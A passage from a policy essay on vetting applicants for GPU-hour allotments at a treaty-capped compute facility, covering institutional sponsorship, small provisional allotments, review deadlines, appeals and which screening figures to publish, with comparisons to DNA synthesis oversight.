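A sponsoring institution can also supervise the applicant's work, but it will take fewer risks on applicants if it could be punished heavily for their violations. Under the new American DNA policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI, and the penalty can be the loss of federal funding for up to five years. A university facing that risk would have good reason to sponsor its own professors and turn down a refugee. As with sponsoring states, the facility should therefore not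 penalize universities for honest mistakes.

Sponsorship also gives work to people who may not have time for it. 王 reports that Esvelt expects the DNA policy to greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety officers. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* warns that such rules can overburden poorly resourced institutions while adding little protection. A small university in Malawi might have one administrator for work that an American university assigns to a department, so the facility should pay for that administrator's time or accept another sponsor.

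Small allotments with light checks would let people start while staff look for better evidence. An applicant whose identity is reasonably clear but whose file is incomplete might get 2,000 GPU-hours, worth about $10,000. If all 20 fronts in the example got this allotment and pooled it, they would have 40,000 GPU-hours, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 6% of the draft treaty's limit for a training run. That is still enough to adapt an existing model for a harmful purpose, and an easy route would attract more than 20 fronts. The facility should therefore limit each person to one such allotment and still run the search for listed parties.

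Deadlines protect applicants whose files might otherwise be neglected, but their effect depends on what happens when staff miss one. Automatic approval would give front organisations a reason to submit confusing applications, while automatic refusal would let staff clear cases by ignoring them. A late case could instead go to a senior reviewer, and the applicant could receive the small allotment while waiting, provided no identity or sanctions question remained open. Managers should also check whether refusals rise just before the deadline.

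None of this replaces an appeal. The 2010 DNA guidance left out a formal appeal process because suppliers could already turn down orders for many reasons, as Epstein and colleagues recount. That reasoning works in a market with dozens of suppliers but not for a single facility under a cap.

### Figures to publish

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for DNA suppliers that a facility could adapt. By 2030 they want 90% of suppliers to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests, and buying DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Setting both targets is sensible, because staff could meet the first by refusing nearly everyone. A facility might aim to catch 90% of test applicants acting as fronts while wrongly refusing no more than 1% of honest ones from any region.

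Each year it should publish these figures, broken down by region and by type of applicant (state body, university, firm or lone researcher):

- applications received, approved in full, approved in part, refused and abandoned
- GPU-hours requested and granted
- the share of applicants flagged, and the share of those whom reviewers later cleared
- the median time to a decision, and the time for the slowest tenth
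- appeals, and how many succeeded
- suspensions, and how many the facility reversed
- the results of paired honest test applications
- staff hours per decision, and what applicants spent on documents, from a yearly survey.

The facility should count abandoned applications as well as refusals. Successful appeals are useful evidence of mistakes but undercount them, because a discouraged student is less likely to appeal than a company with a lawyer. If a region has only a few applicants, the facility should combine its figures with another region's so that readers can't identify the applicants.

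The facility should be more careful about publishing detection rates. If it published its misses by region, front organisations would learn where to register. Monrad and colleagues similarly want suppliers' disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which supplier might let an order through. The facility should publish the overall share of test fronts it caught, and give the regional breakdown only to its auditors and a small committee of the board.
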